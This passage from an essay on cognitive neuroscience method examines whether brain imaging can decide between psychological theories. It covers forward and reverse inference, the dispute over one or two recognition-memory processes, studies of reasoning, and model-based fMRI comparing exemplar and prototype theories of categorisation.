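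The weak form is also limited because it shows only that some process differs between the conditions, which may not be the process in dispute. Page gives the example of hearing "run" and "rough". According to one proposal, "run" also activates areas involved in movement, and "rough" activates areas involved in touch. Nobody would conclude that people look up the two words by different methods. The extra activity could come from thinking about what the words mean after finding them.

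The strong form would let a researcher identify a process from the active region, as the study of reading numerals tried to do, but it is much harder to believe. *The morphospace of the brain-cognition organisation* (2024) notes that working memory, spatial attention and language produce overlapping patterns of activity. *Mapping Mental Function to Brain Structure* argues that the usual brain-mapping strategies may be fundamentally unable to find regions selective for one process. Henson's defence of the strong form in *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* (2005) allows the physical unit to be a network of interacting regions. This makes the strong form more plausible, since two processes could share a region and still have different networks, but it also means that activity in one region is no longer enough to identify a process.

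### Five ways the mapping could fail

Someone who thinks that scans cannot test cognitive theories might attack the mapping itself. Roskies considers five objections of this kind.

Roskies points out that damage to a small area of the brain often disrupts one ability and leaves others intact. This is a reply to the suggestion that cognitive processes don't map onto particular brain areas, and that any part of the brain can do any job, just as any part of a computer's memory can hold any data. Coltheart's own field relies on the same pattern of damage. Caramazza and Coltheart explain that local brain damage can separate abilities because the mind consists of fairly independent components. Local damage could hardly do that if every component were spread evenly through the brain.

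**The mapping is too fine for scanners.** A cubic millimetre of cortex contains something like 100,000 neurons, so it could hold several specialised networks. Roskies agrees that it probably does, but says evidence from brain damage and electrical recordings shows that the brain is also organised at larger scales. Scanners can sometimes pick up finer detail too. Researchers have used activity in a volunteer's visual cortex to predict which way the lines in a picture were tilted, even though the groups of neurons that respond to each tilt are less than a millimetre across. She admits they could do this only because they already knew how that area works. Her reply refutes the claim that scanners always miss the relevant differences, but it doesn't help much with the two reading routes, where there is a specific reason to expect intermingled neurons.

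Roskies accepts that different processes often share a brain region, but says that activity there should still make us somewhat more confident in a process we already had reason to expect. Researchers can also try to separate the processes with fMRI adaptation. Volunteers repeat one task until the neurons involved respond less, then switch to another task. If the region's response is still reduced, researchers conclude that both tasks use the same neurons, and if it recovers, that each task has its own. The method needs tasks that engage the two processes separately, and it assumes that the same neurons always do the same thing. Page doubts this assumption because networks in the frontal lobes seem to reconfigure quickly when a task changes.

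The most serious objection to the weak form is that different regions may do the same job, as in the tone map. Roskies gives a similar example from the primary visual cortex, where many small groups of neurons seem to perform the same computation on different parts of the scene. She replies that we should ask what is likely, and that different regions are more likely to be doing different things. When people practise a movement, for instance, the brain circuits they use change, and it would be odd if the new circuits performed exactly the same computations as the old ones. She adds that duplication seems to decline at later stages of visual processing, but concedes that nobody knows how much there is at the levels that interest psychologists.

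Experimenters can reduce this problem by keeping the stimulus fixed and changing only the task. In both the tone map and the visual example, the stimulus changes. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* describes three studies that gave volunteers the same arguments and asked about either deduction (does the conclusion have to be true?) or induction (is it probable?). Any difference in activity between the two tasks cannot be due to the wording of the arguments.

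**The mapping exists only at a scale that doesn't interest psychologists.** On this view, every process that matters to a cognitive theory is either mixed in with others or duplicated elsewhere, and the differences that scanners detect are irrelevant. Roskies suspects that Coltheart would choose this option. She replies that mental functions range from whole tasks to the operations of small groups of neurons, and that cognitive psychology isn't confined to one scale. It would also beg the question to define "interesting" processes as those a scanner can't detect.

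Roskies repeatedly puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, which is fair when the sceptic claims that scans can never matter. But a researcher who claims that a particular scan favours a particular theory also bears a burden of proof, and Roskies complains that imaging papers rarely discuss the assumptions they depend on.

### How much doubt the evidence can survive

Roskies's replies make a linking assumption plausible but not certain. An invented example shows how much that uncertainty matters. Suppose theory A is that people add small numbers by counting but remember the answers to multiplications, and theory B is that they remember the answers to both. Result X is that adding and multiplying activate different brain regions. The linking assumption is that, in this experiment, different processes use different regions and the same process always uses the same ones.

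If the assumption holds, X has a probability of 0.9 under theory A, because the scanner might miss a real difference, and 0.2 under theory B, because the tasks might differ in some way that nobody intended. If the assumption fails, X has a probability of 0.5 under both theories. Suppose we are 70 percent confident in the assumption, whichever theory is true. Then:

P(X | A) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

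P(X | B) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29

If we began by thinking the theories equally likely, finding X should make us 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.29), or about 73 percent, confident in theory A. If we were certain of the assumption, our confidence in theory A would rise to 82 percent. It would rise to only 60 percent if we were 30 percent confident in the assumption, and it would stay at 50 percent if we were sure the assumption was false. Doubts about the mapping therefore weaken the evidence gradually, and the scan becomes worthless as evidence only when we are almost sure that the assumption is false.

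The example assumes more than the weak form. The weak form makes X unlikely under theory B, but it does not make X likely under theory A, because counting and remembering might share a region. If we lower the figure of 0.9 to 0.5 to allow for this, X raises the probability of theory A to only 63 percent. X is still some evidence for theory A, even though theory A no longer predicts it.

This assumes that A and B are the only theories worth considering. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* extends the formula to any number of theories. It also warns that two tasks can produce different activity for uninteresting reasons, such as people answering "yes" more often in one of them.

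Result X is also weak evidence for the linking assumption. In the original example, averaged over the two theories, X has a probability of 0.55 if the assumption holds and 0.5 if it fails, so observing X raises our confidence in the assumption only from 70 percent to about 72 percent. Researchers therefore need other ways to test it.

### Testing a linking assumption

Brain damage provides one kind of test. In 1994 Tulving and colleagues proposed, mainly on the basis of scans, that the left side of the prefrontal cortex is more involved than the right in storing verbal memories of events, and that the right is more involved in retrieving them. If so, patients with damage on the right should have had trouble retrieving such memories, but Page reports that they did not. Researchers eventually attributed the activity on the right to a process that checks memories after retrieval. This fitted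 an earlier observation that patients with damage there tend to repeat themselves when they recall a list.

Page tells this story to show that scans can mislead, and in this case they did. The story also shows that researchers can test a linking assumption, find it wrong and replace it. The failure was evidence only against a specific claim about where retrieval happens, not against the weak form, which makes no claim about where any process happens.

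Evidence for a link between a cognitive process and a brain area sometimes comes from brain damage. Caramazza and Coltheart describe studies of a patient, DF, that helped researchers distinguish seeing an object's shape to recognise it from using its shape to guide a movement. The studies also led to the proposal that part of the lateral occipital cortex, towards the back of the brain, is crucial for consciously recognising shapes but not for guiding movements.

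These inferences have their own assumptions, including one that Henson mentions, that a patient's difficulties come from a damaged part of the normal system and not from a new strategy or from rewiring after the injury. Magnetic stimulation avoids some of this uncertainty, because researchers can briefly disrupt a region in a healthy volunteer who has had no time to adapt. It is also a good way to test whether activity is a by-product. If disrupting the movement areas leaves people just as quick to recognise the word "run", they probably don't need those areas to recognise it.

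Stimulation and brain damage are less useful for finding out whether two regions do the same job. Suppose disrupting one region impairs only addition and disrupting another impairs only multiplication. The regions might contain different processes, or separate copies of the same process. The kind of error people make would be a better clue. For example, damage to the visual cortex on either side causes the same kind of blindness, in opposite halves of the visual field, which suggests that both sides do the same job.

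Henson doubts that imaging alone could prove the general assumption of a systematic mapping. He treats it as a working hypothesis that we should judge by the success of the whole field. This standard is reasonable but hard to apply, because researchers often use the assumption to decide what counts as a success. *The morphospace of the brain-cognition organisation* makes the related complaint that our picture of cognition depends largely on theories and experiments used to validate each other.

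Researchers could build a more useful record from pairs of tasks for which behaviour has already settled whether people use the same process, by counting how often the scans differ within a pair. If the scans differed for 45 out of 50 pairs with different processes, and for 10 out of 50 pairs with the same process, we would have an empirical basis for figures like 0.9 and 0.2. Roskies suggests something similar, using data from scans, brain damage and physiology to estimate how likely two brain areas are to share a function. Yarkoni (2010) reviews tools for combining the results of hundreds or thousands of imaging experiments, which could supply some of the data. Agreeing on the pairs would be difficult, since Henson and Coltheart could not agree on whether behaviour had settled even the two disputes about reading aloud.

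## Forward inference and the recognition memory dispute

The weak form of systematic mapping is enough for what Henson calls forward inference. An experimenter looks for two conditions that involve different processes according to one theory and the same processes according to its rival. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, the first theory gains support. Henson's main example is an old dispute about whether people recognise things using one kind of memory or two. His group's work on it shows that researchers can use forward inference to correctly detect a second process that is not the one in dispute.

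### Arguing from a region to a process

Many imaging papers argue in the opposite direction. Researchers who scanned rats, for example, saw more activity in the striatum when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine. Other studies had linked the striatum to reward, so the researchers concluded that suckling was the more rewarding of the two. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called this reverse inference and used Bayes' rule to work out how much it is worth:

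P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / [P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)]

The answer depends mainly on how selective the region is, meaning how much more often it is active when the process is present than when it is absent. Poldrack estimated this for Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language, using a database of 3,222 comparisons between experimental conditions. A cube 20 millimetres wide in this area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19 percent) and in 199 of the other 2,353 (8 percent). Activity there is about 2.3 times as likely when a task involves language. If we are 50 percent confident that people are using language, seeing this activity should raise our confidence to 69 percent, but if we are 20 percent confident, it should rise only to 36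 percent.

By a common convention, a ratio of 2.3 counts as weak evidence. Poldrack found that a cube 4 millimetres wide gave a ratio of 4.5, and one 40 millimetres wide gave 1.7. Even the ratio of 4.5 is evidence only for "language", a much broader label than any process in a cognitive theory.

Forward inference does not need selective regions. If two regions were both active in hundreds of unrelated tasks, a reverse inference from either would be almost worthless, but a suitable difference between them could still show that two conditions involve different processes.

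Henson still thinks researchers need reverse inference. Without it, they could not say that a second experiment had found the same pattern as the first, or connect a process in one theory with a process in another.

### Patterns that one process cannot produce

Coloured patches in different places on two brain maps are not enough to show a qualitative difference. Analysts colour a voxel only if its activity passes a statistical threshold, so a region may be missing from one map because its activity fell just short. Henson therefore requires an interaction between region and condition, meaning that the change in activity from one condition to the other must differ between the regions.

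A single process can produce an interaction between region and condition. In an invented example, region 1 has an activity of 0 at baseline, 1 in condition A and 3 in condition B, while region 2 has 0, −1 and −3. Activity rises from A to B in region 1 and falls in region 2. Both changes could occur because condition B requires three times as much of one process as condition A, if that process excites region 1 and suppresses region 2. To rule out this explanation, Henson requires, in addition to the interaction, that both regions move in the same direction from baseline in at least one condition.

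Regions can also differ in how their blood supply responds to neural activity. If region 1 again has 0, 1 and 3, and region 2 has 0, 2 and 2.5, there is an interaction and both regions rise from baseline. But the interaction might arise only because region 2's blood flow levels off sooner. For fMRI, Henson therefore recommends also looking for a crossover, in which one region is more active in A and the other in B.

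Activities of 0, 3 and 1 in region 1 and 0, 1 and 3 in region 2, for the baseline, A and B respectively, pass all these tests. This pattern is hard to explain with a single process because the two regions imply different rankings of how much of the process each condition involves. If activity in region 1 always rises with the process, the order from least to most is baseline, B, A. If activity in region 2 always rises with the process, the order is baseline, A, B, and if it always falls, the order is B, A, baseline. Neither matches the order from region 1. Psychologists call this pattern a reversed association.

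The requirement about baseline matters even when there is a crossover, because one process can produce what looks like a perfect separation. For example, the amount of the process might be 5 at baseline, 8 in condition A and 2 in condition B. If region 1 responds only to amounts above 5 and region 2 only to amounts below 5, their activities at baseline, in A and in B could be 0, 3 and 0 in region 1 and 0, 0 and 3 in region 2.

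All these tests assume that a region's activity is monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction as the process increases. Without that assumption, a single process can produce even the pattern that passed. Suppose the amount of the process is 0 at baseline, 1 in condition A and 2 in condition B. Region 1 responds most to a moderate amount, so its activity is 0, 3 and 1, while region 2's activity rises throughout, from 0 to 1 to 3. Page's tone map is a real example of non-monotonic activity, because each patch responds less to pitches above or below its own.

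In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, Henson (2011) argued that monotonicity is a modest assumption, and that imaging has an advantage over most behavioural experiments because it measures many regions at once. In one study, volunteers judged whether a number was larger or smaller than a target. Their response times depended on how far the number was from the target and on whether it appeared as a numeral or a word, and the two effects were additive. Sternberg had treated additive effects as support for separate processes. Henson pointed out that a single process would also produce them if distance and format both added to the difficulty of the judgement and the process took longer for harder judgements.

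The scans in the same study were more informative. Roughly speaking, one region responded to distance but not format, and another to format but not distance. No single quantity could produce this, because it would have to put the conditions in one order for the first region and a different order for the second. But the argument depends on the missing effects being truly absent, and a scanner can easily fail to detect a small effect. A reversed association would avoid this problem, but Henson acknowledged that few imaging studies had found a clear one.

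### One kind of memory or two

We can be sure we know a face without being able to say from where. Dual-process theories of recognition hold that this feeling of familiarity and the recollection of details, such as when and where we met the person, come from different memory processes. Single-process theories hold that memories differ only in strength.

Psychologists usually study recognition by showing people a list of words and later asking them to pick those words out from a mix of old and new ones. According to the single-process theory, every test word produces a memory signal of some strength. The signal tends to be stronger for old words than for new ones, but the ranges overlap, so people choose a cut-off and call a word old if its signal is above that cut-off.

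In a common version of the task, people respond "Remember" if they recall some detail of seeing the word earlier and "Know" if it is merely familiar. Many experiments have found that a change in conditions affects Remember and Know responses differently. Single-process theorists can explain this apparent evidence for two processes by assuming two cut-offs on memory strength, a low one for Know and a high one for Remember. Suppose longer study strengthens every memory, moving 30 words from Know to Remember and 10 from New to Know. Remember responses rise by 30 and Know responses fall by 20, even though only the strength of the memories has changed. Henson credits John Dunn, among others, with showing that single-process models can explain such results.

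People's reports are also an imperfect guide to what they retrieved. In *Could masked conceptual primes increase recollection?*, Taylor and Henson (2012) flashed a word just before each test word, masked so that people would not notice it. Flashing the test word itself produced more Know responses. Flashing a word with a related meaning produced more Remember responses, but only when the experiment mixed the two kinds of flash. One explanation they considered is that an association that comes to mind easily can feel like recollection, even when people don't know why it came easily. A difference in brain activity between Remember and Know responses is therefore not necessarily a difference between recollection and familiarity.

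### The Remember/Know scan

In 1999 Henson and colleagues scanned 11 volunteers during a Remember/Know task. The posterior cingulate, near the midline towards the back of the brain, was more active for Remember than for Know responses, while a region on the right side of the frontal lobe was more active for Know. Both regions were also more active for recognised words than for correctly rejected new words. Henson argued that if Remember simply means "stronger", the two responses should differ only in the amount of activity, so the crossover favoured the dual-process theory.

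The statistics were weaker than this suggests. The original report did not include the test for an interaction, and Henson applied the result to the dispute only afterwards. He also chose the regions because they differed between the responses in the same data, which makes a significant interaction more likely to appear by chance. Henson notes that researchers have to correct for this, and that it is an issue for his own examples. He counted the difference as qualitative only by assuming that neural activity affects the blood signal in the same way in both regions.

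On the single-process theory, words that people call new have the weakest memories, Know words have stronger ones, and Remember words have the strongest. The posterior cingulate became more active as memories got stronger. Activity in the frontal region did not change monotonically with strength, since it was higher for Know words than for new words but lower again for Remember words. The single-process theory could still explain this if the frontal region is most active for memories of middling strength.

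Henson's group suspected that when a word seems familiar but brings back no details, people might check their memory more carefully before answering. The frontal activity could reflect this checking, which the group called monitoring, rather than a second kind of memory.

The group tested the idea in *Confidence in recognition memory for words* (2000), in which twelve volunteers judged whether words were old or new and whether they were confident. If activity in the frontal region reflected memory strength, it should have changed steadily from confident "new" responses, through unconfident ones, to confident "old" responses. If it reflected monitoring, it should have been highest for unconfident responses, whether "old" or "new", because the strength of these words lies closest to the cut-off. Henson reports that the results fitted monitoring. The posterior cingulate was again most active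 when people were confident that a word was old.

Later work supports this interpretation. Fleck, Daselaar and colleagues noted in *Role of prefrontal and anterior cingulate regions in decision-making processes* that the right frontal area is often active in tasks that don't involve memory. They compared word recognition with judging which of two coloured areas was larger, and attributed the frontal activity to decision processes that the tasks share. Hutchinson (2015) used five levels of confidence and found a similar division within the left parietal lobe. One area became more active the more strongly people perceived a word as old, and another became more active the more uncertain they were.

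A single-process theorist can now explain both scans by proposing that people judge every word by the strength of one kind of memory, and monitor their judgement when the strength is close to the cut-off. Coltheart argued that, because this explanation exists, the 1999 scan had not distinguished between the theories. Henson replied that the explanation was a new theory because it has two processes, although only one is a memory process.

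Henson is right that the original single-process theory had to change. But the dispute was about the number of memory processes, and the monitoring account keeps that number at one. The forward inference had detected a second process, and the group needed another experiment to learn that it was probably a decision process. That experiment did not show that there was only one memory process either. In their 2000 report, the group still linked the confident recognition of old words to recollection.

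Monitoring was a useful alternative explanation because it made a prediction the group could test. Henson contrasts it with the common complaint that two conditions produced different activity only because one was "more difficult". He thinks this complaint is weak unless the critic says what makes the condition difficult and how an experimenter could vary the difficulty without altering the process under study, since that process may itself cause the difficulty.

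### The hippocampus and the perirhinal cortex

Researchers then looked for a second memory process in the medial temporal lobe, deep in the side of the brain. Dual-process theorists usually associate recollection with the hippocampus and familiarity with the nearby perirhinal cortex. *Medial temporal lobe activation during encoding and retrieval of novel face-name pairs* reports that the 1999 scan had found little difference in the medial temporal lobe between Remember and Know responses, but that another study found more hippocampal activity for Remember responses. The paper also warns that the task can turn into a simple confidence rating unless people answer in two steps, which are hard to fit into a scan.

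Henson wrote in 2006 that later studies had separated familiarity from recollection even after controlling for decisions. Perirhinal activity fell when words were familiar and did not seem to depend on confidence or similar factors. Activity in the hippocampus and some parietal areas rose when people recollected details. Henson took this as renewed support for the dual-process theory.

These findings avoid the monitoring problem, but they don't clearly meet Henson's own criteria. One region's activity falls while the other's rises, as in the first invented example, and a single memory strength could produce that. For example, perirhinal activity could be 0 for new words and −2 for both familiar and recollected words, while hippocampal activity is 0 for new and familiar words and 2 for recollected words. Perirhinal activity might fall with small increases in strength and then level off, and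 hippocampal activity might rise only for very strong memories, in which case both would change monotonically with strength.

In 2013 Staresina, Henson and colleagues tested this possibility by recording from electrodes inside the hippocampus and perirhinal cortex while people made several kinds of memory judgement. The psychologist Evan Heit's review, *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, describes the study among possible extensions of forward inference. The team used state-trace analysis, which generalises the reversed association, to plot one region's activity against the other's, with a point for each condition. If the points fit a curve that only rises or only falls, a single quantity could explain both regions' activity, even if one region responds far more steeply or levels off sooner.

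The points did not fit such a curve. The conditions came in a different order in the hippocampus than in the perirhinal cortex, so the two regions could not both be tracking memory strength unless activity in one of them changed direction as strength increased. This is much stronger evidence than the 1999 scan because it does not depend on how activity affects blood flow, and it concerns regions that researchers already had independent reasons to connect with memory.

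The result does not completely rule out a single-process theory. Henson pointed out in 2011 that two regions can perform the same process on different inputs. If earlier regions have already processed those inputs differently, the two regions can produce a reversed association. The result would then show only that there were at least two processes somewhere in the two regions or earlier ones. If later regions also affect earlier ones, the two processes could be anywhere in the network.

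Some theories divide the medial temporal lobe by the type of material it handles. On these theories, the perirhinal cortex might be important for recognising objects and faces, and the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex for recognising scenes. If regions differ only in the type of material they handle, different activity in them need not indicate different ways of remembering.

### Patients and the current state of the dispute

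Brain damage provides a test that does not depend on recordings of activity. Argyropoulos, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory*, studied MH, a 51-year-old man. A brain abscess had damaged his right perirhinal cortex thirty years earlier, but his hippocampus appeared intact. Such cases are extremely rare. MH had poor familiarity but normal recollection, as did NB, an earlier patient with similar damage. Compared with seven patients with hippocampal damage, MH was more impaired in familiarity and less impaired in recollection.

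Memory strength alone can't easily explain this crossover, since weaker memories should reduce both scores. But the hippocampal patients also had worse familiarity than healthy volunteers. Across all their patients, Argyropoulos and colleagues found that a smaller hippocampus went with poorer recollection, as the theory predicts, but familiarity was related to the size of the parahippocampal cortex and not the perirhinal cortex. They suggested that slight damage to the parahippocampal cortex might explain the poor familiarity of both MH and the hippocampal patients.

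They called their data the most compelling support yet from brain damage for dual-process models. The findings are stronger evidence for two processes than for any particular location for familiarity. However, the crossover rests on a single patient, and one of the two tests estimated recollection and familiarity from the pattern of people's confidence ratings. Henson had listed such patterns among the data that both theories can explain, so a single-process theorist might reject the estimates from that test.

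Electrical recordings from the scalp also suggest two processes. They show one difference between old and new words over the middle of the forehead, which researchers associate with familiarity, and another over the left parietal lobe, which they associate with recollection. MacKenzie and Donaldson (2007) wrote that much of this evidence favours the dual-process theory, but contrasted it with work by Yovel and Paller.

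Many researchers now take the distinction for granted. In 2024, *Comparing episodic memory outcomes from walking augmented reality and stationary virtual reality* called it "relatively well established", but noted that psychologists still disagree about how best to separate the two processes in a task. Researchers also still debate how independent the two pathways through the medial temporal lobe are, according to *fMRI signals of pattern separation in the neocortex and hippocampus*, published in January 2026. That paper's results support a division by content, in which the perirhinal cortex supplies information about individual items and the parahippocampal cortex supplies their spatial context.

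Some of the disagreement may come from using "single-process" for two different claims, that there is only one memory signal and that people decide on a single scale. Henson observes that the mathematics of strength and cut-offs describes how people decide, not what they retrieve. Someone might retrieve both a feeling of familiarity and a specific detail, then combine them into one overall strength of evidence. The person's answers would fit the single-process model perfectly, although two kinds of memory had contributed. Recordings have given good reason to doubt the first claim but not the second, so someone who defends only the second can accept nearly all of the evidence from the medial temporal lobe.

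### Objections to the logic of dissociations

In psychology, two abilities dissociate when something affects one but not the other, and doubly dissociate when something else does the reverse. Neuropsychologists had long used dissociations in patients to argue for separate processes, and Henson describes forward inference as the same kind of reasoning applied to another measurement.

The philosopher Edouard Machery argues in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* that inferences like Henson's are less secure than inferences from patients. One consideration in his favour is that activity in a region, unlike damage to it, can't show that people need the region. As *In search of a recognition memory engram* notes, the activity may merely reflect activity elsewhere.

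This objection is serious for a claim about what a region contributes, but forward inference requires no such claim. Even if a region only reflects activity elsewhere, a qualitative difference in its activity still indicates that something differed between the conditions. As the 1999 scan illustrates, it is hard to find out what differed. Evidence that a region is necessary for the task would help, and Henson says that a forward inference is more valuable when it involves regions whose disruption impairs performance in the same task.

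Chater's *How much can we learn from double dissociations?* also questions the inference from patients. It considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. For example, saying a word and writing it might share nine steps and differ only in the tenth, which controls either the mouth or the hand. Damage to the mouth step would impair only speech, and damage to the hand step would impair only writing, giving a double dissociation. A forward inference would be correct here, since the tasks do differ in one process, but it would be wrong to go on to infer two separate language systems.

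Guy van Orden and Kenneth Paap reject the whole approach. They argue that every part of the brain affects every other part, so no experiment can change one process and leave the rest unchanged. They also argue that researchers who claim to isolate a process have assumed from the start that a separate process exists. Henson conceded that he had difficulty reconciling the brain's dense connections with the assumption of separable parts. But he pointed out that cells are also complex and interconnected, and that biologists began to understand them by isolating their components. He added that the objection applies to behavioural experiments as much as to scans.

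He was similarly practical when asked whether different brain activity for pictures of Chinese and Japanese food would mean that people have a separate module for each cuisine. He said that one might infer this if the data met his criteria, but that one would then run more experiments. Researchers could replace the pictures with words, for example, to find out whether the difference came from the colour or shape of the food. This is sensible, but it means that a qualitative difference is often a reason to look for the process responsible. It supports a particular theory only after researchers have excluded the other candidates.

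### Forward inference in studies of reasoning

Heit applied Henson's argument to a different dispute, about whether people use the same processes for deduction and induction. Mental model theory, for example, holds that people picture a situation in which the premises are true and then look for counterexamples. Its supporters have extended it from deduction to induction. Dual-process theories propose a quick, associative process and a slower, more analytical one, which contribute in different proportions to deduction and induction.

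Heit found four studies that compared the two tasks. All four reported somewhat different activity, and in three, induction produced more activity in the left frontal lobe, though the exact location varied. He concluded that the studies are good evidence for the dual-process theories.

That conclusion seems too generous if we apply Henson's criteria. More activity in the left frontal lobe during induction could mean that induction requires more of a process that deduction also uses. To exclude this, the studies would need to find another region that was more active during deduction, and activity in both regions would have to change in the same direction from baseline in at least one task. Heit does not mention either result in his account of the studies.

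Heit also describes a study by Jérôme Prado and colleagues that compared two kinds of deduction and comes closer to meeting the criteria. Arguments containing "if" produced more activity in part of the left frontal lobe, and arguments about spatial relations produced more in a region towards the back of the right hemisphere. This crossover counts against a theory in which all deduction uses the same processes, but it does not favour any one of the many theories that allow different processes. He notes that researchers could even adapt mental model theory to predict it.

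In a forward inference, a theory that proposes an extra process can gain support from a difference almost anywhere in the brain, while a theory that denies the process gains support only if no difference appears. Incidental differences between tasks therefore tend to favour the theory with the extra process. Using a mathematical model of how people decide, Heit and Caren Rotello reinterpreted brain scans that had seemed to show several reasoning processes in people whose prior beliefs conflicted with logic.

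In other imaging studies, researchers tried to test theories of reasoning by looking at which hemisphere was active. They linked mental model theory to the right hemisphere, because mental models are spatial, and linked the left to a rival theory in which people apply logical rules to sentences. Many of the studies found activity in both. Heit doubts that this result mattered much, since supporters of either theory would be unlikely to abandon it because of which hemisphere was active. Some researchers had also suggested that left-hemisphere activity was compatible with mental models, because people have to understand the sentences before they can picture anything. Heit sees more promise in combining scans with mathematical models that specify a theory's processes well enough to predict how activity should change between conditions.

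## Rival theories with precise predictions about brain activity

Many of the theories in the 2006 exchange were only a sentence or two long, such as "there are two attention systems". Supporters of such a short theory can decide after the scan what it should have shown. They have less freedom if the theory is written as equations, because anyone can calculate what it implies on each trial. Researchers have also tried to get supporters of rival theories to agree, before the recordings, which results would count against each theory.

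### How model-based imaging works

In model-based imaging, researchers first write each theory as a set of equations that calculates the probability of each answer from what a volunteer saw. The equations contain a few adjustable numbers, such as how much attention the person pays to colour. The researchers set these to the values that make the volunteer's actual answers most probable. They then run the adjusted model through every trial and record an intermediate quantity from its calculations. Finally, they check how closely brain activity follows that quantity from trial to trial.

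Researchers can check one voxel at a time, using the model's quantity as X in the regression Y = Xβ + ε, where Y is the voxel's activity. Or they can train a decoder, a program that predicts the quantity from the pattern of activity across many voxels, and test it on trials left out of the training.

To choose between two theories, researchers need a quantity that differs between the models even when they give the same answers. They also need both models, because a good fit from one shows at most that people could work that way. Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, complain that researchers in most imaging studies use only one cognitive model and so take for granted that it is right. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, make much the same complaint about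 using language models to explain human thinking.

### Stored examples or an average

Mack and colleagues applied the method to an old dispute about how people sort things into categories. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* defines exemplar theories as those in which we compare a new item with the individual category members we remember. In prototype theories, we compare it with an abstract average that has all the category's most typical features. For example, we would recognise a dog by its resemblance to dogs we have met if an exemplar theory is right, and by its resemblance to a typical dog if a prototype theory is right.

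An invented example shows how the two models can give the same answer while their internal values differ. Suppose insects can have long legs, spots and red wings. You study three insects from category A, each with a different pair of these features, and three from category B, each with a different one. The average A insect has all three features and the average B insect has none. The similarity of two insects is 1 if they are identical, and is multiplied by 0.2 for every feature on which they differ. Each model's probability of answering "A" is the insect's similarity to what the model has stored for A, divided by its total similarity to everything the model has stored, which we will call the match.

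| | Exemplar model: chance of "A" | Exemplar model: match | Prototype model: chance of "A" | Prototype model: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A insect you studied | 73% | 1.49 | 83% | 0.24 |
| New insect with all three features | 83% | 0.72 | 99% | 1.01 |

Both models classify both insects as A, and both give the new one a higher probability of being classified that way. Because each model has a few adjustable parameters, it would be hard to tell them apart by people's answers. But the match is higher for the studied insect in the exemplar model and for the new insect in the prototype model.

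In the real experiment, 20 people learned to sort nine objects, five in one category and four in the other. They saw each object 20 times and were told after each answer whether they were right. Then, in the scanner, they sorted the same nine objects and seven new ones, 18 times each, without feedback. Mack and colleagues fitted both models to each person's behaviour during learning. Both models predicted the answers in the scanner well, and only one person's answers clearly favoured either model.

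The scans separated the models much better. Mack and colleagues trained decoders on activity across the whole brain to predict each model's match. The decoders' output correlated with the exemplar model's match at 0.67 on average, and with the prototype model's at 0.46. The researchers compared the models person by person using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells you about another. Brain activity was more consistent with the exemplar model in thirteen people, more consistent with the prototype model in one, and equally consistent with both in six.

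They also tested the method on simulated brains of 5,000 voxels, in which 5 percent of the voxels followed one model's match and the rest were noise. The method identified the correct model whichever one they had used to generate the activity. For instance, when they used the prototype model, its mutual information averaged 2.76, against 0.01 for the exemplar model. The real scans could therefore have favoured prototypes, so the study passes Coltheart's "suppose the opposite" test.

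It also comes closer to meeting his terms than the studies in the 2006 exchange did. Neither theory refers to the brain, and psychologists had argued over them for more than thirty years.

### What a decoder might pick up

Mack and colleagues' linking assumption is that if a model describes how people do the task, its internal quantity should be easier to decode from their brain activity than a wrong model's. They argue that many brain states can correspond to one mental state, but that different mental states require different brain states. Unlike Henson's assumption, theirs doesn't require processes to map onto brain regions in any particular way, because the decoder can use a pattern anywhere in the brain.

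Their argument gives a reason to expect some trace of the right quantity, but it doesn't show that the wrong quantity will leave a fainter one. In the insect example, the exemplar model's match is higher for the insect you studied. Someone who sorted by prototype but also recognised the objects from training might therefore have brain activity that followed the exemplar model's match. Showing each object eighteen times would reduce the difference in familiarity but might not remove it. The exemplar model did better in areas including the posterior parietal cortex, which Mack and colleagues note other studies have linked to remembering events.

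The exemplar model is more complex than the prototype model, but complexity alone doesn't explain its success, because it beat a model with even more adjustable parameters. It also beat a version that gave no extra attention to useful features, so the decoder was probably not just picking up how alike the objects looked. Researchers could test the familiarity explanation by giving people the same training, then scanning them while they look at the same objects but do something other than sort them. If the exemplar model did just as well there, its success would be weak evidence about sorting.

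Mack and colleagues accept that any such result depends on the task, the data and the models compared, and that one study could not settle the debate. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations in a perceptual single-category task* (2022) found signs of both prototype and exemplar representations in the same people while they learned a category of abstract patterns. Activity in visual and parietal areas tracked similarity to the prototype, and exemplar representations appeared in memory areas, including the hippocampus. In *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* (2026), on concept learning in autistic adolescents, activity followed the prototype model in four clusters of voxels and the exemplar model in one. One of the four was in the right lateral occipital cortex, although lateral occipital activity had fit the exemplar model better in 2013.

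We shouldn't judge the theories by how many clusters match each one, since an important process could occupy very little cortex. But the later studies make it hard to believe that people form only one kind of representation. An exemplar theorist can reply that people store an average but don't use it to decide. The theory that people use both exemplars and prototypes is hard to test, because it would fit almost any scan if the mixture can be in any proportion. Its supporters would have to predict beforehand which tasks should favour exemplars and which should favour prototypes.

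### A contest between theories of consciousness

Mack and colleagues chose the match as the measure for their test, and a prototype theorist who had no part in that choice could reject it afterwards. The Cogitate Consortium, an international group that tests theories of consciousness, tried to prevent this kind of rejection by having supporters of two theories help write the predictions. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the consortium's first experiment.

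Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters expect the relevant network to be mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, in a burst called ignition that depends especially on the prefrontal cortex.

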